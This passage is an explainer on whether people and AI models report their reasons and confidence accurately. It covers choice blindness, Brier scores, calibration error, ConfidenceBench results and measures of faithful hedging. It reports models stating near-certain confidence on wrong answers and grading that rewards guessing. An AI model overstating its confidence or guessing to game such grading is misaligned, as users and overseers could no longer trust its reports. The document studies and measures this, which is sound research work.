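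Newell and Shanks give another defense of the shoppers, which they credit to Smith and Miller. Shoppers looked at the stockings one pair at a time from left to right. If a shopper's rule was to prefer each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last, she would end up with the rightmost of four identical pairs. She would have chosen by quality, and position would have affected only the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday, though the day of the week didn't influence her choice.

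This is plausible, but the experimenters never asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in this way. Even if the shoppers had done so, one who said "because these are sheerer" would have given a reason that contained a false claim about the stockings. Her belief that they were sheerer could still have led to her choice.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study's sceptical readers confuse a decision process with its causes, and that the proper object of introspection is the process. A shopper might know exactly how she compared the stockings without knowing what influenced the comparison. This argument defends introspection but gives little support to the accuracy of stated reasons, since a person who says "because" is making a claim about causes.

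The amount of self-knowledge researchers find can depend on how they ask. Newell and Shanks describe a study of 13 stockbrokers in which the importance they said they gave to different facts correlated only 0.34 with the weight those facts carried in their decisions. In another study, general practitioners decided whether to prescribe drugs such as cholesterol-lowering pills to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, the doctors saw 12 bar charts, each showing how heavily one doctor had relied on the various facts about the patients, and picked the three most like their own approach. They included their own chart 48% of the time, against 25% expected by chance. The doctors recognised something about their judgements, though a close colleague might have picked out the same chart.

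In a third set of experiments, people rated how much they were relying on each clue at every decision, and their ratings corresponded well with the clues' actual influence. Newell and Shanks recommend asking people during the decision, or as soon afterwards as possible, about information that bears directly on it. They also recommend that the same cues be present as when the person decided, and that there be no pressure to give a respectable answer. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor questions weaken much of the evidence for unconscious influences, but think the review understates the evidence that remains.

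### Explaining a choice they never made

The stockings study also shows only that position influenced the group. It cannot identify any particular shopper who would have chosen differently in another arrangement. Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

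People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure was at most 26% when every sign of detection was counted, including those from interviews afterwards. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Some people explained their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, so that feature cannot have led to the choice. Others cited a feature that only their original choice had, such as a smile when the face in the photograph they were holding was solemn. Many answers were too general to classify as true or false.

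On average, explanations of the switched choices were as detailed, emotional and certain as explanations of real ones, so a listener could not have used the speaker's certainty to tell them apart. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people invent reasons for their real choices too, but the experiment does not establish this, because invented and remembered reasons might sound alike.

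Researchers have found choice blindness in moral judgements, reports of symptoms and consumer choices, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, secretly switched jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

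However, people may notice more than they say. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents detected about 10% of the changes at the time but more than half in retrospect. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) investigated this gap by having 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, with eight switches per person. Participants reported 56% of the switches at the time but correctly identified 84% after the researchers explained the trick.

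Ten of the 41 had not reported any switches, yet they later identified as many as the others did. Nine of the ten said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture they were shown. Pupils also widened more after switches than after ordinary trials, even when people said nothing. This suggests people reacted at the time and did not just work out the answer later, though a wider pupil does not prove conscious awareness.

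The finding does not show that the Swedish participants were keeping quiet. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out fear of speaking up. Grassi and colleagues also used no card trick, showed each picture for five seconds before asking about it, and switched more pictures per person, all of which may have made the switches easier to notice. Their result does show that the same false explanation can come from someone who missed the switch and is honestly mistaken, or from someone who noticed it and is being insincere.

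### Testing "because its border is regular"

A researcher could apply these lessons to the reasons dermatologists give for their diagnoses. Suppose she edits photographs of skin lesions so that half show a regular border and half a ragged one, and independently changes the patient's age in the notes. The dermatologists all cite the border as their reason. Two possible sets of results, measured as the share of "benign" diagnoses, would lead to different verdicts on that reason.

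| What the doctors saw | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Regular border, age 19 | 90% | 90% |
| Ragged border, age 19 | 60% | 90% |
| Regular border, age 70 | 70% | 40% |
| Ragged border, age 70 | 40% | 40% |

In result A, the border changes the share by 30 percentage points and the age changes it by 20, so the doctors' reason is true of them as a group but incomplete. In result B, the border has no effect on the share, so the reason is false of the group. A researcher who changed only the age would have found an unmentioned influence in both cases and might have called both reasons false.

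She should ask the doctors for their reasons while they are looking at the photographs. She should also ask other doctors, who see only a description of the experiment, to guess what will matter. If the second group also guesses "the border", result A shows that the first group's reason is accurate, but not that they learned it by looking inward.

### How sure people are, and how right

Stated confidence is easier to test than stated reasons, because the experimenter can mark the answers. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists, a young man's life story in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him, on which guessing would have scored 20%, and said how sure they were. Their average confidence rose from 33% after the first instalment to 53% after the last, while their accuracy rose only from 26% to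 28%.

People can also be badly overconfident when they claim to be nearly certain. In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people for the odds that their answers to factual questions were right. Answers given odds of 100 to 1 should be right about 99% of the time, but only about 73% of them were.

Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued in 1991 that researchers tend to pick questions on which ordinary knowledge misleads. When they asked German students which of two randomly drawn German cities was larger, the overconfidence disappeared. In 1999 Joshua Klayman and colleagues found little general overconfidence on two-choice questions, but a great deal when people gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true value. Overconfidence therefore varies with the questions, and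 a grader cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's figures. American weather forecasters, who give probabilities of rain daily and soon learn the outcome, were well calibrated in studies from the 1970s.

The simplest measure of overconfidence is *bias*, the average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right. In another study from 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Their average confidence was 68% and their accuracy was 53%, a bias of 15 percentage points. Bias doesn't measure whether people were more confident in the answers they got right.

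Two hypothetical dermatologists, Gray and Hill, each diagnose 100 lesions and get 70 right. Gray says he is 90% sure every time. Hill says she is 98% sure about 60 lesions and gets 54 of them right. She says she is 78% sure about the other 40 and gets 16 right. Her average confidence is also 90%, so both have a bias of 20 points.

Researchers can measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Gray scores 0.5, which is chance, and Hill scores about 0.79. Gray says "90%" every time, so patients who knew his record could only read it as 70%. A patient who knew Hill's record could read her "98%" as 90% and her "78%" as 40%, and would know when to seek a second opinion.

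Discrimination depends partly on the difficulty of the task. A doctor looking at blurred photographs has little evidence about the lesions, and so little about her own mistakes. In 2012 Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction based on *d′* ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. They estimate the *d′* that would produce a person's confidence ratings if she used all her evidence in making them, call this *meta-d′*, and divide it by her actual *d′*. If a doctor's *d′* is 2.0 and her meta-*d′* is 1.2, the ratio is 0.6, so her confidence reflects less evidence than her diagnoses do. The ratio can exceed 1 if she notices something new after answering.

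Good discrimination does not show that the doctor has privileged access to her own mind either. If a colleague who sees the same photographs can predict her mistakes as well as she can, her confidence may reflect only how difficult the photographs look.

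## Testing an AI system's stated confidence against results

Researchers test an AI system's confidence against results much as psychologists test people's. They first have to get a confidence figure from the system, and that figure depends on how they ask for it.

### Asking for a figure

The simplest method is to ask for a number along with the answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added the same instruction to every question in a multiple-choice test. The instruction was to give a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, with the explanation that 100 means completely certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked for a probability for every option, and rescaled the probabilities when they did not add up to 1.

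Researchers can also show the model an answer, whether or not the model wrote it, and ask how likely it is to be right. Michael and colleagues did this with 2,000 ready-made answers, half of them deliberately false.

A model can also express confidence in words, which the grader converts into numbers. If the grader decides beforehand that "probably" means 70%, the model can turn out to be overconfident or underconfident when it uses the word. If the grader instead sets the number to the share of "probably" answers that were right, the word is calibrated by definition, and the grader can test only whether "probably" answers are right more often than "possibly" ones.

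Simply asking a model how confident it is can produce figures that are almost useless. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 1,000 trivia questions and had it state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. It gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers, but only 57% of the answers were right. Asking a model to discuss its uncertainty before giving a figure can help a little. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried this on one overconfident model in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on unfamiliar subjects shrank from 46 percentage points to 39.

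The scale used to state confidence also affects how well it matches results. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to use several scales. On mathematics, probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the words "low", "medium" and "high" did (0.82 against 0.74, where 0.5 is chance). On other subjects, the words were closer to the model's actual accuracy.

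A confidence figure that looks precise may be rough. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five. For reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, the share was 61%. A model that says "85%" may only be rounding as people do, though a listener may assume, as with Justice Kagan's 1.3 million televisions, that a calculation produced the figure.

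### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way to score probability forecasts. For each answer, the grader takes the stated probability $p$, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The *Brier score* is the average over all $n$ answers, where $y$ is the 1 or 0:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible score is 1.

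Suppose a system always says it is 90% sure but is right 70% of the time. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each wrong one adds 0.9², or 0.81. Its expected score is

$$0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$$

If it honestly said 70%, it would expect a better score:

$$0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$$

If a system's chance of being right is $c$ and its stated confidence is $q$, its expected Brier score is $(q-c)^2 + c(1-c)$. The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is zero when $q$ equals $c$. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If $c$ is 70%, stating 90% instead worsens the expected score by 0.04, and so does stating 50%.

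The squaring is essential. If the grader averaged the unsquared distances between the stated probabilities and the results, the same system would score 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so it would get its best (lowest) score by claiming to be certain.

### Calibration error and resolution

The Brier score combines several qualities in one number. To measure calibration alone, researchers often use *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. In each bin they find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

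$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\right|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) can depend on how answers are grouped into bins by confidence. Suppose a system gives 60% confidence on 50 questions and gets 80% of them right, then gives 80% confidence on another 50 and gets 60% right. With a separate bin for each confidence level, its ECE is 0.20. With a single bin, the errors cancel and its ECE is zero.

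ECE also misses something that the Brier score picks up. Take Gray and Hill, the two hypothetical dermatologists who each got 70 of 100 diagnoses right. Gray always said 90%, while Hill was right on 54 of 60 lesions at 98% and 16 of 40 at 78%. Both have an ECE of 0.20, but Hill has a better Brier score. In 1973 Allan Murphy, also a meteorologist, showed how to split the score to explain such differences:

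$$B = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(f_b - o_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(o_b - o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $f_b$ is the confidence stated in group $b$, $o_b$ is the share of right answers in that group, and $o$ is the share of right answers overall. *Resolution* is high when the share of right answers differs between levels of stated confidence.

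| | Gray | Hill |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.040 | 0.062 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.060 |
| Uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.212 |

Gray could become perfectly calibrated by saying 70% every time, like the program that answered "benign, 85%" to every photograph. His ECE would fall to zero and his Brier score to 0.21, but his resolution would stay at zero. If Hill corrected her two figures to 90% and 40%, her Brier score would fall to 0.15. For this reason, Wang and colleagues report a measure of discrimination alongside ECE.

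### What one wrong answer proves

One wrong answer given at 90% confidence is weak evidence that a system is miscalibrated. A system that is right 70% of the time is only three times as likely to make that error as a calibrated one. Three errors in ten such answers are still weak evidence, because a calibrated system would make at least that many about 7% of the time. With 15 errors in 50 answers, that chance falls to about 7 in 100,000.

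A single answer can refute a stated confidence only if the system claimed complete certainty. One error refutes "100%", unless the system rounded up from 99.6%. For any other figure, calibration can only be measured over a set of answers, so the grader has to specify the set.

The same model can be overconfident on one set of questions and underconfident on another. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and when judging the ready-made answers, but nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and school reading tests.

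Harder questions lower a model's accuracy more than its confidence, so overconfidence grows with difficulty. Psychologists found this pattern in people long ago and call it the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise. A grader would want to test the skin-lesion system on lesions like those it will be used on, since textbook photographs might be easy enough to hide its overconfidence.

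### Confidence about one-off events

Some statements of confidence concern a one-time event, such as "there is a 90% chance that these two companies will merge by June". If the companies don't merge, nobody can rerun the year to see how often they would have. The skin lesion example is similar. Damani and colleagues note that once a model has given an answer, that answer is already either right or wrong. The probability describes how strongly the model's limited information supports the answer.

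A grader can still pool the merger forecast with the system's other 90% forecasts, even those about elections or rainfall, and count how many came true. This assumes that 90% means the same thing across subjects, which the hard-easy effect gives some reason to doubt.

For some one-off events, statistics supply a probability to compare with. Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval on this idea. They told a model only a person's sex and the age the person had reached, and asked it to guess the age at death. The model also had to give the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. No real person's death entered the scoring. Instead, they calculated the probability from US government life tables. If the model guesses age $k$ and the allowed error is $r$ years, the chance of being right is

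$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that someone of that sex and age survives to age $i$, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, but the true chance was 10%. Within 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 81% and the true chance was 92%. The five reasoning models did much better than the six chat models. Their stated confidence averaged 53.5%, against a true average of 54.2%, and its correlation with the true chances was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had an average stated confidence of 80% when the true figure was 53%.

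The models' training data may have included the life tables, which would make this test easier than most forecasting. The comparison is also fair only because the model has so little information about the person. If it were told that the man was a heavy smoker, the figure for all men his age would no longer be the right standard, and someone would have to choose a narrower group.

A grader can sometimes find an error in a system's stated confidence before the outcome is known. If a system gives a 70% chance that two companies will merge and a 50% chance that they won't, at least one figure is wrong. Damani and colleagues tested for this kind of error by asking a model the same question repeatedly and adding up the confidence it gave to different answers, only one of which could be right. On unfamiliar subjects, the totals tended to exceed 100%, even for a model they had trained to be calibrated.

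### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues published their test, ConfidenceBench, in July 2026. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 in each of four categories. They keep the questions private so that models cannot learn them in training. The spatial questions ask about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. The mathematics questions punish small slips. The word-lookup questions ask for details such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The "unknowable" questions need direct knowledge of some particular thing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

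Fifteen models answered each of the 200 questions three times. A volunteer with internet access also answered them all, with one minute per question. The random baseline is a Brier score of 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence each time.

The last column below, calculated from the accuracies, gives the score each model would have had if its stated confidence on every question had been its overall accuracy.

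| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE | Score for always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| *Human volunteer* | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.201 |
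| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.239 |
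| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, which they take to be Claude Opus 4.6. The Brier scores alone hardly support this, because the two models tie to three decimal places and each varied by more than that between runs. The last column makes a better case. Gemini could have scored 0.143 just by stating its accuracy every time, so its varying figures improved its score by 0.040. Opus 4.6 improved its score by 0.079, twice as much. Gemini knew more of the answers, while Opus was better at telling which of its answers were wrong. The volunteer improved by more than either, though one person is a thin basis for comparing people with models.

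Five models did worse than the random baseline, but that baseline is hard to beat. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence on every question scores 0.24, which is also worse than the random guesser, whose stated confidence is correctly low. The same is true of any model that has an accuracy between 25% and 75% and states that accuracy every time. All five models are in that range, and four of them scored roughly what they would have scored by doing this, or a little better. The fifth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, clearly failed. Most of its confidence figures were either near 25% or above 80%, and the high ones had little to do with whether it was right.

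Refusals slightly complicate the ranking. Some models declined to quote copyrighted books, and the test scored each refusal as a random guess at 25%. GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer 19% of the time. If it would have been overconfident on those questions, refusing improved its score.

### What has changed since 2022

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that models could give calibrated confidence if asked in a suitable way, for example by using the probability the model gave to "true" for a proposed answer. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that, for models trained on human feedback, written confidence figures were better calibrated than output probabilities. Miao Xiong and colleagues found the same year that written figures were often too high, though less so in more capable models.

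In a small comparison by Michael and colleagues, the stated confidence of GPT-4o and two Llama models was slightly better calibrated than their output probabilities, which supports Tian's finding. The link Xiong found with capability now holds only partly. On ConfidenceBench, larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. The main change is that the best models now use the whole scale. Claude Opus 4.6 gave both high and low figures, and its answers were right more often when the figures were higher.

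Newer models still give wrong answers with high confidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models 41 finance questions, three times each, with the answers in a folder of documents. GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence at 90 or more for all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5, and 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers a rating of 90 or more, averaging 94.5, and 95% of them were right. Its ratings in the eighties were less accurate, since only 65% of those answers were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, Fable's most confident answers had an average rating of 93.5, and 89% of them were right.

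These gaps may be overstated. Sánchez's automatic grader sometimes marked a correct answer wrong, for instance because it was written as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". With the irrelevant documents present, the six models gave a confidence of at least 80 for 72% of their wrong answers, but a provisional regrading cut that share to about half. The study is also small, and its questions and instructions differ from those of ConfidenceBench, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is worse calibrated than GPT-5.

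### Why models overstate their confidence

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text and receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. This is a proper scoring rule, so a model whose probabilities were consistently too extreme could lower its penalty by making them more moderate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain why models tend to be calibrated at that stage. The paper reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after the first stage and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces answers and learns from rewards. The measurements concern GPT-4's output probabilities, not confidence figures it wrote, but they suggest that poor calibration starts late in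 training.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score even if it has only a 5% chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed worked this way. They also asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

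One proposal is to state a confidence target $t$ in the test instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At a target of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point (0.95 − 0.05 × 9).

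This argument explains why models guess, but it explains less well why they write "98%" next to the guess. A test that marks only the answer neither rewards nor discourages exaggerated confidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that human raters may encourage it. If people prefer assured answers, training on their ratings will teach a model to sound assured.

Damani and colleagues tested the effect of rewards more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. In one version of the training, they rewarded the model only for right answers, so a lucky guess earned as much as a well-supported answer.

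That model reached 63% accuracy, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that gave 100% confidence for every answer would get the same two scores. On six sets of questions not used in training, the trained model's ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. However, the model was already badly overconfident before this training, so the reward cannot be the only cause.

### Training with a scoring rule

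In the other version, Damani and colleagues also graded the confidence figure. The model earned

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $q$ is its stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usual reward minus the Brier score. If an answer has a chance $c$ of being right, the expected reward works out to $c^2 - (q-c)^2$. The model does best by stating its true chance, and among honest statements it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

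Not every proper scoring rule would work here. With the logarithmic penalty from the first stage of training, a model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right and honestly stated 50% confidence would have an expected reward of about −0.19. It would do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, for a reward of zero.

| Training | Accuracy, training subject | ECE, training subject | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
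|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

In Damani's experiment, grading the model's stated confidence nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training subject and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, not from asking the model to discuss its uncertainty. Without that discussion, the trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.09. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar result, with the ECE falling from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose slightly.

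The gain was smaller on other subjects, where the average error was still 21 percentage points. A buyer who sees a calibration figure based on the developer's own test questions should therefore expect worse calibration on different questions.

Wang and colleagues identify another limit, which is that in reinforcement learning a model learns only from the confidence figures it produces. The three small reasoning models they examined gave figures below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, so they got little feedback on low figures. After training with Damani's reward, one model's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

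To fix this, Wang and colleagues teach the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning starts. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target halfway between the share of attempts that succeeded and its own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 attempts succeed, the right answers get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. Most of the raw targets are 0% or 100%, so they then pick equal numbers of examples for every target. With this preparation, the ECE after training with Damani's reward fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects.

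Training with few low-confidence examples can make a model slightly worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, as happened in Cacioli's experiment with Gemma. His original plan kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. When he added the questions it usually got wrong, its score for separating right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.55 to 0.77. But it then stated almost only 5% or 95% confidence, and those answers were right 22% and 77% of the time, respectively. Its accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 points. Cacioli had not planned this second attempt and calls it exploratory.

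Damani's and Wang's training methods also need known correct answers, because the reward depends on whether each answer was right. A skin-lesion system trained this way on biopsied lesions could still be miscalibrated on harmless-looking lesions that nobody biopsies.

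## Testing an AI system's stated confidence against its own state

An AI system can be right about 85% of the lesions it labels "85%" even if that figure doesn't reflect the system's own state. To test whether it does, a grader compares the figure with the system's intrinsic confidence (for instance, how often it gives the same diagnosis when asked again) rather than with biopsy results. If the stated and intrinsic confidence agree, the system is *faithfully calibrated*, whether or not its diagnoses are right.

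A system can pass either test and fail the other. In this table, intrinsic confidence means agreement among 100 repeated answers.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Calibrated** | It says 85%, repeats its diagnosis 85 times, and is right about 85% of such lesions. | It says "benign, 85%" for every photograph in a clinic where 85% of lesions are benign. It repeats its diagnosis 100 times. |
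| **Miscalibrated** | It says 98% and repeats its diagnosis 98 times, but is right about only 60% of such lesions, because it misreads smooth-edged melanomas. | It says 98%, repeats its diagnosis 55 times, and is right about 55% of such lesions. |

The system at the bottom left is like a doctor who gives an honest but wrong opinion, which a court would call sincere. A grader needs biopsy results to tell it from the system at the top left, and also needs repeated answers to tell the two calibrated systems apart.

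### Comparing words with repeated answers

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, set out a way to measure this that works for hedges as well as figures:

1. Split the model's reply into separate claims.
2. Rate how decisively the reply states each claim, as the probability a reader would give the claim from the wording alone.
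3. Ask the model the same question 20 more times. The intrinsic confidence in a claim is the share of these replies that do not contradict it.
4. Find the gap between the two numbers.

For a reply with $n$ claims, where $d_i$ is the decisiveness of a claim and $c_i$ the intrinsic confidence in it, the faithfulness score is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|d_i - c_i|$$

Suppose a system replies, "This lesion is probably benign. Its border is regular." Readers take "probably" to mean about 70% and take the second sentence as certain because it has no hedge. In 20 further replies, the system calls the lesion malignant nine times and the border ragged four times.

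| Claim | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lesion is benign | 0.70 | 11/20 = 0.55 | 0.15 |
| The border is regular | 1.00 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 0.20 |

The average gap is 0.175, so the reply scores 0.825. Hedging too much lowers the score as much as hedging too little, and the score doesn't depend on the true diagnosis.

Yona and colleagues used a language model, Gemini Ultra, to do the rating and counting. On 100 answers, its confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the team's own labels.

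A plain average of $F$ flatters models that face easy questions. If a model is 95% confident on average and never hedges, it scores 0.95 without adjusting its wording to anything. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten equal bands of intrinsic confidence, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and give each band the same weight:

$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\bar{F}_b$$

Here $\bar{F}_b$ is the average faithfulness in band $b$, and cMFG stands for conditional mean faithful generation. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest band and 0.95 in the highest, and its average across all bands is 0.5. Yona and colleagues use 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to the model's confidence.

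Wording unrelated to a model's confidence can sometimes score above that baseline. For example, a model that called every answer a coin flip would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. A score of 0.7 therefore can't show by itself that a model's words follow its confidence, so a grader should also check whether the two rise and fall together.

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models on factual questions. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged. When told to hedge if unsure, the best model scored 0.70, but its hedges were only weakly related to its confidence.

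### Reasoning models and hedging words

Readers may take hesitant phrases in a reasoning model's written steps as signs of doubt. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) rated how decisive each step sounded. They tested seven open models on five sets of questions, including mathematics, science and law. They estimated the model's confidence in each step in three ways: from its internal activity, from its token probabilities, and by having it continue ten times from the same point and counting how many continuations agreed with the original step.

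Most scores fell between 0.64 and 0.78, which Gani and colleagues call moderate. These scores may overstate how well the models' wording matches their confidence, because they adapted cMFG to cover only the range of confidence each model used. This raises the score a model gets when its wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model whose confidence runs from 50% to 100% can score 0.75 by always sounding certain.

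Across whole pieces of reasoning, the rank correlation between wording and confidence was 0.63 when the team measured confidence by token probabilities, but only 0.10 when they measured it by repeated continuations. The first figure may be higher partly because token probabilities depend on the choice of words as well as on the claim.

Training a model to reason can make it sound less sure even when its internal confidence doesn't fall. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version of the same model trained on long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, the reasoning version worded its answers less decisively (0.46, compared with 0.80 for the original), though its confidence, estimated from internal activity, was slightly higher (0.89, compared with 0.84). Its score for faithfulness, or how closely decisiveness matches confidence, was therefore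 lower (0.53, compared with 0.82). Prompts that asked reasoning models to express their uncertainty faithfully made their answers more accurate but hardly changed their faithfulness.

These studies measure a model's hedges against what people take them to mean. But if a model consistently used "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a reader who knew this could still rely on the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence across sentences containing it, then used that average to predict the model's confidence when it used the hedge again.

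The predictions were off by 8 to 16 percentage points on new questions from the same set, depending on the model, and by 12 to 29 points on other sets. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26. A hospital that worked out what "probably" means in GPT-5's answers to trivia questions could therefore badly misread the word in a diagnosis.

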